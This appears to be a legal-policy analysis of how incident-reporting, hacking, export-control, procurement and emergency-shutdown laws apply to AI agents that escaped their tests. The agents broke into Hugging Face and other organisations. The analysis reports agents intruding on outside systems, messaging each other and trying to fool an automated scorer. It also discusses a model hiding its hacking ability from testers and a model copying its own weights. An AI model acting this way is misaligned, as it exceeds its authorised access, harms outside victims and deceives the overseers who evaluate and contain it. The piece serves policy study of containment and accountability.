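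Public nuisance concerns interference with rights that a community or a considerable number of people share. The agents took data from one company, so OpenAI could argue that this was a private dispute. The state answers that the danger is continuing and could affect anyone with an internet-connected computer. Its main evidence is OpenAI's admission to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The nuisance claim will depend heavily on how many of the more than 80 incidents reached outsiders, because an agent that breaks a rule inside a sealed laboratory doesn't interfere with any public right.

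OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that OpenAI has produced since July. The state still has to prove its allegations, and the filing of the complaint is the latest confirmed step in the case.

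The state is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it surrender any profits from them. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person the salesmen had misled. If OpenAI's statements misled one million customers, the penalties could reach $2.5 billion per defendant. A court order about future testing may matter more than either figure, since it could in effect impose safety rules on one company that the legislature has not imposed on the industry.

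### Who reports when the developer's system is the attacker

Most cyber incident laws require a report from the organization that suffers the attack. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) gives covered companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. This requirement starts only when a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later delayed its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

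The proposed rule handles autonomous attackers quite well because it covers substantial incidents "regardless of cause". It excludes tests that a system's owner has requested, but Hugging Face had not requested one. However, a company must report only incidents that it "experiences". Hugging Face might have had to report the incident if it was large enough and in a covered sector. OpenAI might have had to report the damage to its own research infrastructure, but nothing would clearly have required it to report what its agents did to Hugging Face.

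British law has the same structure. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, such as water and energy, and some digital businesses, including cloud providers, to report incidents that significantly affect their own services. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the rules to data centers and companies that manage other businesses' IT. It would also require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, and would cover some incidents that could have caused harm but did not. A laboratory that sells hosted AI might count as a cloud provider. Even then, its duty would be to report disruption to its customers, and the Hugging Face break-in apparently didn't disrupt OpenAI's services.

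The EU's NIS2 directive sets similar 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for a wider range of businesses, but again only for incidents that significantly affect the reporting company's services. The first warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the company suspects "unlawful or malicious acts". A victim could reasonably say yes after a break-in by an autonomous agent, since victims see the same break-in whether or not a person directed it. If it later turned out that nobody had committed a crime, the answer would have been legally wrong but still useful as a warning.

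Only the EU AI Act clearly requires the developer of the attacking model to report the incident. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that have signed the voluntary code have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks involving their models and theft of model weights. They have two days if a model is involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face's losses may not have been serious enough to require a report, and the act generally doesn't cover purely internal research models. But according to Alston & Bird, the test also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI might have had to report that model's involvement if it was on the European market at the time.

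| Law | Who must report | Would OpenAI have to report the attack on Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, under the proposed rule | A covered company that experiences the incident | Probably not |
| UK regulations, with or without the bill's changes | A regulated company whose service the incident affects or, under the bill, could affect | Probably not |
| NIS2 | A covered company whose service the incident significantly affects | Probably not |
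| EU AI Act | The provider of a model with systemic risk | Possibly, for a model on the EU market |

A law that relies on victims to report break-ins works only if they notice them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared how the operators of the agents and their victims found out about each set of incidents. Hugging Face detected its own break-in and told law enforcement. None of the three organizations in Anthropic's first disclosure had detected anything. The earliest of those break-ins was in April, and the victims learned of it only on July 27, after Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs. Under such a law, nobody would have reported them during those three months. AISI found its own incident in less than four days, when its monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a research system.

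US state AI laws don't fill the gap either. *Media Monitor* reports that Illinois limits reporting much as California and New York do, and that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the break-ins, so a coalition of state attorneys general had to ask the company for answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model behind the attack as one that OpenAI had "released", although the company had never planned to release its research model. A prompt official report could prevent this kind of error.

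### A British attempt to record new kinds of failure

Several months before the break-ins, Britain considered asking victims for more information about AI. Iqbal Mohamed, an MP, proposed a group of amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the Conservative technology spokesman Ben Spencer moved the lead amendment in committee on February 5, 2026. Companies would have had to say whether an incident involved "failure modes not previously observed in the relevant sector" and an autonomous or adaptive machine-learning system. This would have applied even if someone had prevented the harm. Another amendment would have required that AISI receive technical details within 72 hours.

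Spencer explained the amendments but did not support them, and neither did the minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), a record of the debate, Narayan replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and did not specify any risk factors for reporting. He said singling out AI would place "an undue priority on one category or source of risk". Spencer then withdrew the lead amendment.

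Narayan's reply would be a good reason not to create separate security standards for AI. It is a less convincing objection to adding a question to a form, because a company would already be describing the incident. Officials also can't see a trend in AI failures unless the reports identify them. However, the wording had a practical flaw, because a hospital can't know what other hospitals have observed. The government would be better placed to judge whether a failure was new.

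The amendments would also have left victims to guess what had attacked them. Hugging Face correctly attributed its intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but other companies may see only an intruder using a stolen password. The reports would have gone to AISI, which disclosed in August that its own agents had targeted real people. Officials would have needed another body to examine any report about AISI.

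### Sharing warnings under the 2015 act

A definition in American information-sharing law fits autonomous agents much better. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share warnings about cyber threats as it prescribes. It defines a "cybersecurity threat" as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security of a system or its data. The definition doesn't mention a person, a foreign state or a motive.

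The information that companies may share includes "malicious reconnaissance", which the act defines as a way of probing or monitoring a system for weaknesses that is associated with a known or suspected threat. Despite the label, malice isn't a separate requirement, so Hugging Face could have sent OpenAI or other companies the attackers' technical traces without knowing whether a person or a program was responsible.

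The act's main limits are that it makes sharing voluntary and covers threats to computer systems, not dangerous tendencies in models. If a laboratory discovers that its model hides its hacking ability from testers, it can probably share the specific techniques the model could use against a network. A warning that the model deceives its testers may not qualify, because deception alone doesn't harm a system's security. Representative Latta's broader antitrust proposal would help more in that situation.

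The act has also become unreliable for planning. It expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November and extended it again in early 2026, but only until September 30, 2026. Unless Congress extended it again, the protections for new sharing ended on that date. Information that companies shared earlier stays protected, which would include warnings they exchanged during the July break-ins.

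### Safety incidents and security incidents in Warner's bill

Senator Warner's bill would create a new voluntary channel for AI incidents, which it divides into two kinds. An "artificial intelligence safety incident" is an event that materially increases the risk that operating an AI system will endanger human life, health, property or the environment. An "artificial intelligence security incident" is an event that materially increases either the risk that unauthorized people will extract information about a system, or the ability to manipulate the system to compromise it or an "adjacent system".

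In simple cases, a safety incident is one in which a system endangers people, and a security incident is one in which an outsider attacks the system. It is a safety incident if a medical chatbot starts recommending fatal doses because of a software fault. It is a security incident if a criminal finds a way to make a company's agent reveal passwords. The definitions allow one event to be both, so the criminal's trick could also cause a safety incident if the passwords controlled a hospital's equipment.

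An escape by the system itself fits the safety definition better, but not perfectly. The Hugging Face agents put another company's servers and data at risk, so the break-in qualifies if those count as property. Servers clearly do, but it is less clear that copied data does, since its owner still has it. A break-in that only exposed private messages might endanger neither property nor health.

The security definition could also cover part of the break-in. It doesn't require the manipulator to be human, or even an outsider. The bill mentions a "third party" only in its separate definition of a security vulnerability. The agents traded messages with one another and tried to fool an automated scorer. If the scorer was an AI system, these efforts could count as manipulating one AI system to compromise another. It would be odd for the classification of a major break-in to depend on whether its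 scorer used machine learning.

If a model copied its own weights to a public server, it probably wouldn't be an "unauthorized party", since that phrase normally refers to a person or an organization. But leaving the weights where strangers could download them would increase the risk of outsiders extracting information, so the copying could be a security incident as soon as it happened. The copying might become a safety incident only if the copy could endanger someone.

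These classifications would have modest consequences. The bill would require NIST, the federal standards agency, to distinguish the two kinds of incident in its reporting system and to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident, but not about a security incident. NIST would also have to publish guidance on when an event "materially increases" a risk, and it could use that guidance to explain how to classify an escape. It would be simpler to add a third category for a system that acts on outsiders without authorization, whether or not anyone manipulated it.

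A more serious weakness of the database is that reporting would be voluntary. Outside researchers as well as companies could submit incidents, so the researchers who uncovered the attack on RubyGems could have reported it. But NIST would give priority to systems in critical infrastructure, systems in wide use, and incidents with severe or catastrophic effects. An unreleased research model that broke into one AI company might meet none of these criteria, even though its behavior was one of the year's most important warnings.

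### Whether existing law is enough

Those who think existing law is adequate can reasonably argue that it doesn't need to reach the AI system because it already reaches the company. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive, told Tucker that a tiger's owner is responsible for failing to lock its cage, even if he didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone. Victims can sue for negligence, websites can enforce their terms of use, and states can use consumer protection law. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of contract may be the most immediate claim in AISI's case, because GitHub confirmed that the agent had violated its terms. None of these claims depends on the software's intent. California also obtained the figure of more than 80 incidents through an investigation that didn't require a new AI statute.

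But civil law depends on someone being willing and able to sue. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI, according to *Media Monitor*. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. His suit also benefits from OpenAI's public promises and its long series of incidents. It would be much harder to sue a company for deception or public nuisance if it had openly admitted its tests were risky and its agents had broken into only one business, once.

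The opposing view is that hacking law has a gap when there is no human intruder. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, suggests that Congress may need to act because the law assumes a human intended the break-in. A related argument in Just Security is that the unpredictability of generative AI may protect its developers when a crime requires knowledge or willfulness. This would create a poor incentive, because a developer that understood its models less well would be harder to convict. According to Mills, Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators".

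Bailey doubts that such an amendment would help, since laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral. Congress could meet that objection by making it a crime to recklessly cause unauthorized access by any automated means, which would cover a badly contained worm as well as an AI agent. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards and what containment they relied on. Under a recklessness offense, those records would help a careful laboratory defend itself. The offense would need an exception for security companies that test systems with their owners' permission. It should also require conscious disregard of a serious risk, so that it doesn't criminalize an engineer's honest configuration error.

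The gap in reporting is larger than the gap in criminal law and easier to close. Legislators could require anyone who operates an AI agent to notify the victim and a regulator within 72 hours of learning that the agent had entered an outsider's system without permission. The duty would apply even during tests, regardless of intent or the amount of damage. It would not have been enough at Anthropic, though, because the company didn't know about the April break-in until July. The law would also have to require laboratories to monitor their agents' network traffic and check test records promptly. Otherwise, laboratories could have fewer break-ins to report simply because they checked less carefully.

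## Security laws built around foreign adversaries

Many national security laws apply to AI only when a foreign country, company or citizen buys it, supplies it or receives it. They can keep an American model away from China, but most give the government little power over a dangerous model that an American company builds and keeps at home. Hacking laws, by contrast, apply to both foreign and domestic hackers.

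| Law | Trigger | Could it apply to a domestic model with no foreign involvement? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Someone sends a controlled item abroad or releases controlled technology to a foreign citizen | No |
| US foreign investment screening | A foreign takeover, or certain smaller foreign investments | No |
| UK National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Someone gains control of a company or asset | Yes, but only if the model or its owner changes hands |
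| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | An emergency threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad | No |
| US rules on foreign technology | A company linked to a foreign adversary designs, makes or supplies the technology | No |
| Pentagon supply-chain powers | A risk that someone will sabotage or manipulate a system the Pentagon uses | Yes, under one of two statutes, but only for government purchases |

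### Chips and model weights

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require a license to send listed items abroad. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the list. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes worldwide license requirements for advanced chips and new controls on closed weights, meaning weights the developer has not published. The weights rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while allowing access for those who accepted certain security measures. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of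 the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the new requirements.

Even that rule would not have covered OpenAI's research model while its weights stayed on American servers. It might have applied if the model had copied its weights to a server in Germany. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the Commerce Department can impose civil penalties for illegal exports without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. BIS could therefore have tried to fine OpenAI without proving intent, which is hard to prove in a hacking case. OpenAI could have replied that there was no exporter, because nobody at the company had sent the weights abroad.

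The rules on chips are still in force, and they increasingly depend on who uses a chip as well as where it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume against exporting Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. Exporters must confirm that no banned user will have access to the chips, even remotely, and Chinese buyers must vet their own customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

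In May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to a company outside China if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces this requirement to 2023. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports. A Chinese company could also rent computing power from someone else's data center without receiving a chip. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this by requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

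These tests depend on the customer. Chips in the same overseas data center could need a license if a Shanghai company rented them for a training run but not if a San Francisco company did, even if the resulting models were equally dangerous.

The Commerce Department has already used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Such controls can still affect American users indirectly, because a company that can't reliably tell its foreign customers from its American ones may have to withdraw a model from everyone. But they would do little to contain an internal research model, which has no customers.

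### Takeovers and investments

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses. Congress expanded its powers in 2018 to cover some smaller investments in companies that have critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For example, the committee could review a foreign fund's minority stake in an AI laboratory if the fund got a board seat or access to technical secrets. The committee can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block one.

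Several leading laboratories have foreign investors, which may give CFIUS some power to regulate them, but only through conditions that address a risk arising from the transaction. The committee could stop a fund from seeing a laboratory's model weights, but it couldn't easily require better containment for a model that was just as dangerous before the fund invested.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 is broader because it also applies to British buyers. A minister can review a deal that gives someone control of a company or an asset. Assets include software and technical information, so model weights could qualify. In 2022, the business secretary used this power over assets to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. AI is one of 17 sensitive sectors in which buyers must notify the government before certain acquisitions.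 The original regulations defined the AI sector quite narrowly, as work on identifying or tracking things, advanced robotics, or cybersecurity, but the minister can also review deals outside that definition.

If one British company bought a dangerous model from another, the minister could impose conditions, but only to address risks arising from the sale. If a laboratory trained the same model and kept it, the law would probably not apply.

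### Emergency economic powers and foreign technology

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. A president who has declared a national emergency can use it to block or regulate dealings with property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The emergency must involve a threat that comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States. The property requirement might be fairly easy to meet, since courts read "any interest" broadly and AI companies have foreign shareholders. But a model that an American company trained in Texas does not become a foreign threat just because a Japanese investor owns some of the company's shares.

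A president would have a stronger case for using IEEPA if the model escaped and copied itself to servers in several countries. The president could argue that the threat now came largely from abroad and order American companies to stop doing business with the servers' foreign owners. An order against the original developer would be much harder to justify under the statute.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had to work around this limit. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about securing supplies for national defense, to require reports from American developers. For foreign customers who rented American computing power to train large models, it relied on emergency powers under IEEPA, even though the two groups could have been training identical models.

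IEEPA also supports the rules on foreign technology that began with President Trump's Executive Order 13873 in 2019. The Commerce Department can prohibit dealings in technology that poses an unacceptable risk if its designer, maker or supplier is subject to a foreign adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction. In 2024, the department used these rules to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. It could probably also ban a Chinese chatbot, and perhaps an American product built on a Chinese company's open weights, but not a model that is American throughout.

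### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American AI company, a supply-chain risk to national security. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses." The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

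On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (formerly secretary of defense), gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

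Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's written reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He also cited Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press, and an occasion when its leaders questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

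The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
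| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that section 3252 covers hidden acts of sabotage, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Unrebutted evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin also found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to the company that the two sides were "very close"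 to a deal. Gellis and Masnick report in *supply chain risk* that she vacated the designation and issued a permanent injunction.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under the other statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. In the majority's view, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even if Anthropic had no remote off switch, the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, whose behavior the company would shape through training. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted.

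The rulings interpret the two statutes in compatible ways, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the rulings conflict over why the government acted. In an extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority finds that the Pentagon was reacting to the rejected contract term, not to Anthropic's advocacy. It notes that the Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years and acted only when the negotiations collapsed.

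The exclusion under the 2018 act remains in force. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

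### Terms of use or model behavior

The designation was based mainly on Anthropic's terms of use. Nobody accused Claude of escaping, deceiving its operators or attacking anyone. Its behavior mattered only because the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would train a future version to refuse military tasks or fail at them. The designation is therefore poor evidence that Claude is more dangerous than its competitors.

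The Pentagon's fear has some basis, because a commander whose software stops in the middle of an operation is in the same danger whether or not its developer meant well. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. But both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change. The government said it also needed to keep Claude out of its contractors' work. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already seem to deal with risky subcontractors.

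The majority's reading also has no obvious limit. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for making nerve gas, and each refusal denies the user a function. The Pentagon could therefore probably designate any of those developers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, argued that neighboring words such as "sabotage" limit "manipulate" to subversive and deceptive acts. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic warns in its petition of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "an adversary"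 in the earlier law. That explains why the later act can cover an American company, but it doesn't settle what the company must do to be designated.

If the majority's reading survives, the 2018 act could apply to some dangerous domestic models. For example, if a developer's training accidentally produced an agent that sabotaged military networks, the developer's good intentions would be no defense, so the Pentagon could exclude its products. Because the act requires a "person" to do the manipulating, the government would have to blame the developer's training, not the agent. Exclusion only keeps a product out of government systems, so it would have done nothing about OpenAI's research model.

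### Protecting models from theft

Congress is also considering bills that treat advanced AI as something to protect. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, which would direct the NSA to write guidance on defending AI systems against foreign theft, sabotage and espionage. According to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*, the bill covers advanced models whose capabilities could severely harm national security if stolen. These include models that match or surpass human experts in hacking or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters, as well as in autonomy, persuasion or self-improvement. The NSA would report to the congressional intelligence committees after 180 days and again a year later, with a public version of each report.

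The official title of S. 5252, a Senate bill introduced on August 5, 2026, refers to foreign adversaries "extracting key technical features" of closed-source, American-owned models (PolicySoup, *S. 5252 (119th)*). This would presumably include distillation, a way of copying a model without stealing its weights. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls and sanctions.

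The title of S. 5252 refers to both the attacker's identity and the nationality of the model's owner. If the bill's text follows the title, it would not cover an American company that distilled a rival's model, even if the company removed all the safeguards. The foreign-theft item in the Latta amendment similarly focuses on hostile states.

### When protection and containment conflict

The capabilities listed in the Young–Kelly bill would fit easily into a law about dangerous AI. A model that can hack better than experts is valuable to its owner and dangerous if it escapes, so the same system can require safeguards against both theft and harm to outsiders. The government has treated Anthropic as both a useful supplier and a threat. According to the Northern District of California, agencies were discussing how to use the company's Mythos model for cybersecurity in April 2026, weeks after the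 Pentagon had labeled the company a risk.

Some precautions, such as limits on how much data can leave a server, make it harder both for a spy to steal a model's weights and for the model to copy itself. But defenses against theft are often designed to stop outsiders, and an AI agent may already have passwords and permission to run commands. The NSA's guidance would be more useful if it treated the model as a possible insider threat as well as a target.

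The two aims conflict most clearly over outside testing. Testers can find dangers that a developer has missed, but each additional person with access to the weights increases the risk of a leak. If each copy of the weights has an independent 2 percent chance of being stolen in a year, and a developer keeps one copy and gives one to each of four testing organizations, the chance that at least one is stolen that year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. If the United States revived its controls on weights, a company might also need a license to send a copy to Britain's AISI.

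Remote access reduces this risk because testers can query a model without having its weights. But a safety researcher who sends a model 100,000 questions may look much like a rival trying to distill it. Companies that block suspicious queries could also block useful research, even if S. 5252 never applied to the researchers.

Secrecy can also hide problems from the developer. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude. This protects military plans, but it means the company might never learn that its model had behaved dangerously unless the Pentagon noticed and decided to tell it.

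Governments could reduce these conflicts by having independent testers with security clearances work on the developer's own computers, so that the weights never leave. METR's investigation at OpenAI was fairly close to this, except that OpenAI supplied the data. Testers could publish what a model did while withholding details that would help someone steal it or repeat an attack. The Young–Kelly bill requires a public version of each NSA report, and a law on testing could require testers to publish one too.

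## Government power to shut down an AI system in an emergency

Export controls and procurement bans can keep an AI model away from certain users, but in an emergency officials may need a developer or data center to stop running it within hours. Neither the United States nor Britain has a law written to let officials order this, but both have older emergency laws, mostly meant for wars, shortages and disasters, that could give them some of that power.

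### What American officials could order today

An American president needs a statute to take control of a private business. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A president who wanted to shut down an AI model would therefore need a power that Congress had already granted.

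The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most flexible candidate for ordering an emergency shutdown. It lets the president make companies prioritize certain orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks necessary to promote the national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. He doesn't have to declare an emergency. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply a model, which is much closer to the act's usual purpose than making a company shut one down.

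But the government can also use a power to allocate resources to close a business. In 1942, the War Production Board used a similar wartime power to order nonessential gold mines to shut down, to free their miners and equipment for more useful work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners no compensation. By analogy, a president might assign a laboratory's chips to a military project and leave the dangerous model without chips to run on. But the board wanted the miners for other work, whereas the president would only want the model to stop, so a court might reject the order as a pretext. The government could plausibly answer that switching off an attacking model protects critical infrastructure, but no court has ruled on that argument. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

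The president might also use section 606 of title 47 of the US Code, a part of the Communications Act of 1934 that people sometimes call the president's internet kill switch. The president can close radio stations under it after proclaiming almost any national emergency, but to close a facility for "wire communication" he must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. Data centers rely mainly on fiber-optic cables, so the stricter requirement would probably apply, and it would be hard to describe an American company's malfunctioning model as a threat of war.

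Even after such a proclamation, the president could probably only disconnect the model from the network. The law covers equipment and services that help transmit messages, which is not mainly what the chips that run a model do. Disconnection might stop an attack on outsiders, but it would also cut off everyone else who used the same lines, and it would not stop a copy that the model had already made elsewhere.

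In most emergencies, officials would presumably call the company first. OpenAI quarantined its research model after the July break-ins without a government order. Legal powers matter more when a company disagrees about the danger, or fears losing customers to a competitor if it alone shuts down its system.

### What British ministers could order today

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives British ministers much of the power that Alex Sobel wants new clause 12 to create. His case for the clause assumes that they have no such power. In the Commons debate of June 16, 2026, he asked whether a minister should not have a "big red button" for data centers and AI systems, and he cited the 2004 act as a precedent (Hansard, 2026).

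The act covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, as well as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, damage to property, and disruption of health services or of supplies such as money, water and energy. The emergency can be under way or "about to occur". The monarch formally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if arranging this would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything that an act of Parliament can, including banning activities and confiscating or destroying property. Ministers could therefore use them to order a data center to switch off a model.

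The regulations must be urgent, necessary and proportionate. They last for at most 30 days, although ministers can make new ones, and they lapse seven days after reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. They can create offenses punishable by up to three months in prison, which may not deter the directors of a very rich company. The act's definition of an emergency also has a gap. If an AI agent secretly copied intelligence files without endangering anyone's life, property or supplies, that might not qualify, because the part about national security covers only war and terrorism.

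Ministers have a narrower power under the Communications Act 2003. A minister who reasonably believes it necessary for public safety or national security can require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a network provider's service. This could cut a data center off from the internet, but an AI model could keep running inside it.

Sobel's assumption is therefore wrong if it means that ministers would be powerless, but it is right that no British law now in force provides a shutdown power designed for AI or requires data centers to prepare for a shutdown order. Ministers did not use the Civil Contingencies Act's emergency powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so data center staff would probably first read the Act's provisions during the emergency. Preparing data centers for such an order may be the most valuable part of Sobel's proposal.

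The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that another part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Part 4, would already deal with such emergencies. It would let ministers issue directions to a regulated company if an actual or threatened compromise of its systems created a risk to national security. Narayan said a direction could require a company to "cease using and isolate an AI model". A minister could clearly use this power to make a water company stop using a model, but it is less clear that he could make the model's developer stop running it for everyone else, unless the developer was itself a regulated company.

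The government has since proposed to widen Part 4 considerably. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes amendments from Baroness Lloyd, the technology minister in the Lords, that would extend directions to providers of "essential goods or services". These are ones without which an activity essential to the economy or daily life would be at risk of disruption. If hospitals came to rely on a model, its developer could count as such a provider. Ministers would first have to make regulations naming the developer or a category of companies that included it. In urgent cases the regulations could take effect before Parliament approved them, but would normally lapse after 28 days without its approval.

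Another of Lloyd's amendments would create "vendor-related directions". A minister could make a company disable or stop using a supplier's product if its use posed, or could pose, a risk to national security, even if no system had been compromised. This resembles the power the government used in 2022 to make telecoms companies remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks.

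| Law | Trigger | Could it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act | A need to promote the national defense | Possibly, by assigning its chips to other work |
| 47 U.S.C. 606, wired networks | A proclaimed state or threat of war | Only by disconnecting it |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | A serious emergency that has begun or is about to occur | Yes, for up to 30 days at a time |
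| UK Communications Act | A reasonable belief that action is necessary for public safety or national security | Only by disconnecting it |
| Part 4 of the UK bill, as introduced | A compromise, or threat of one, that creates a national security risk | Yes, within a regulated company |
| Part 4 with the government's amendments | The same, or a risk from using a supplier's product | Yes, and perhaps at the developer too |

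### How an order would work under the AI Kill Switch Act

Much of the U.S. House bill concerns preparation. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would have 180 days from enactment to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. Companies might therefore have to build these controls about three months before the standards appeared.

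An emergency order would involve these steps:

1. The homeland security secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and activity records, warns operators and users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
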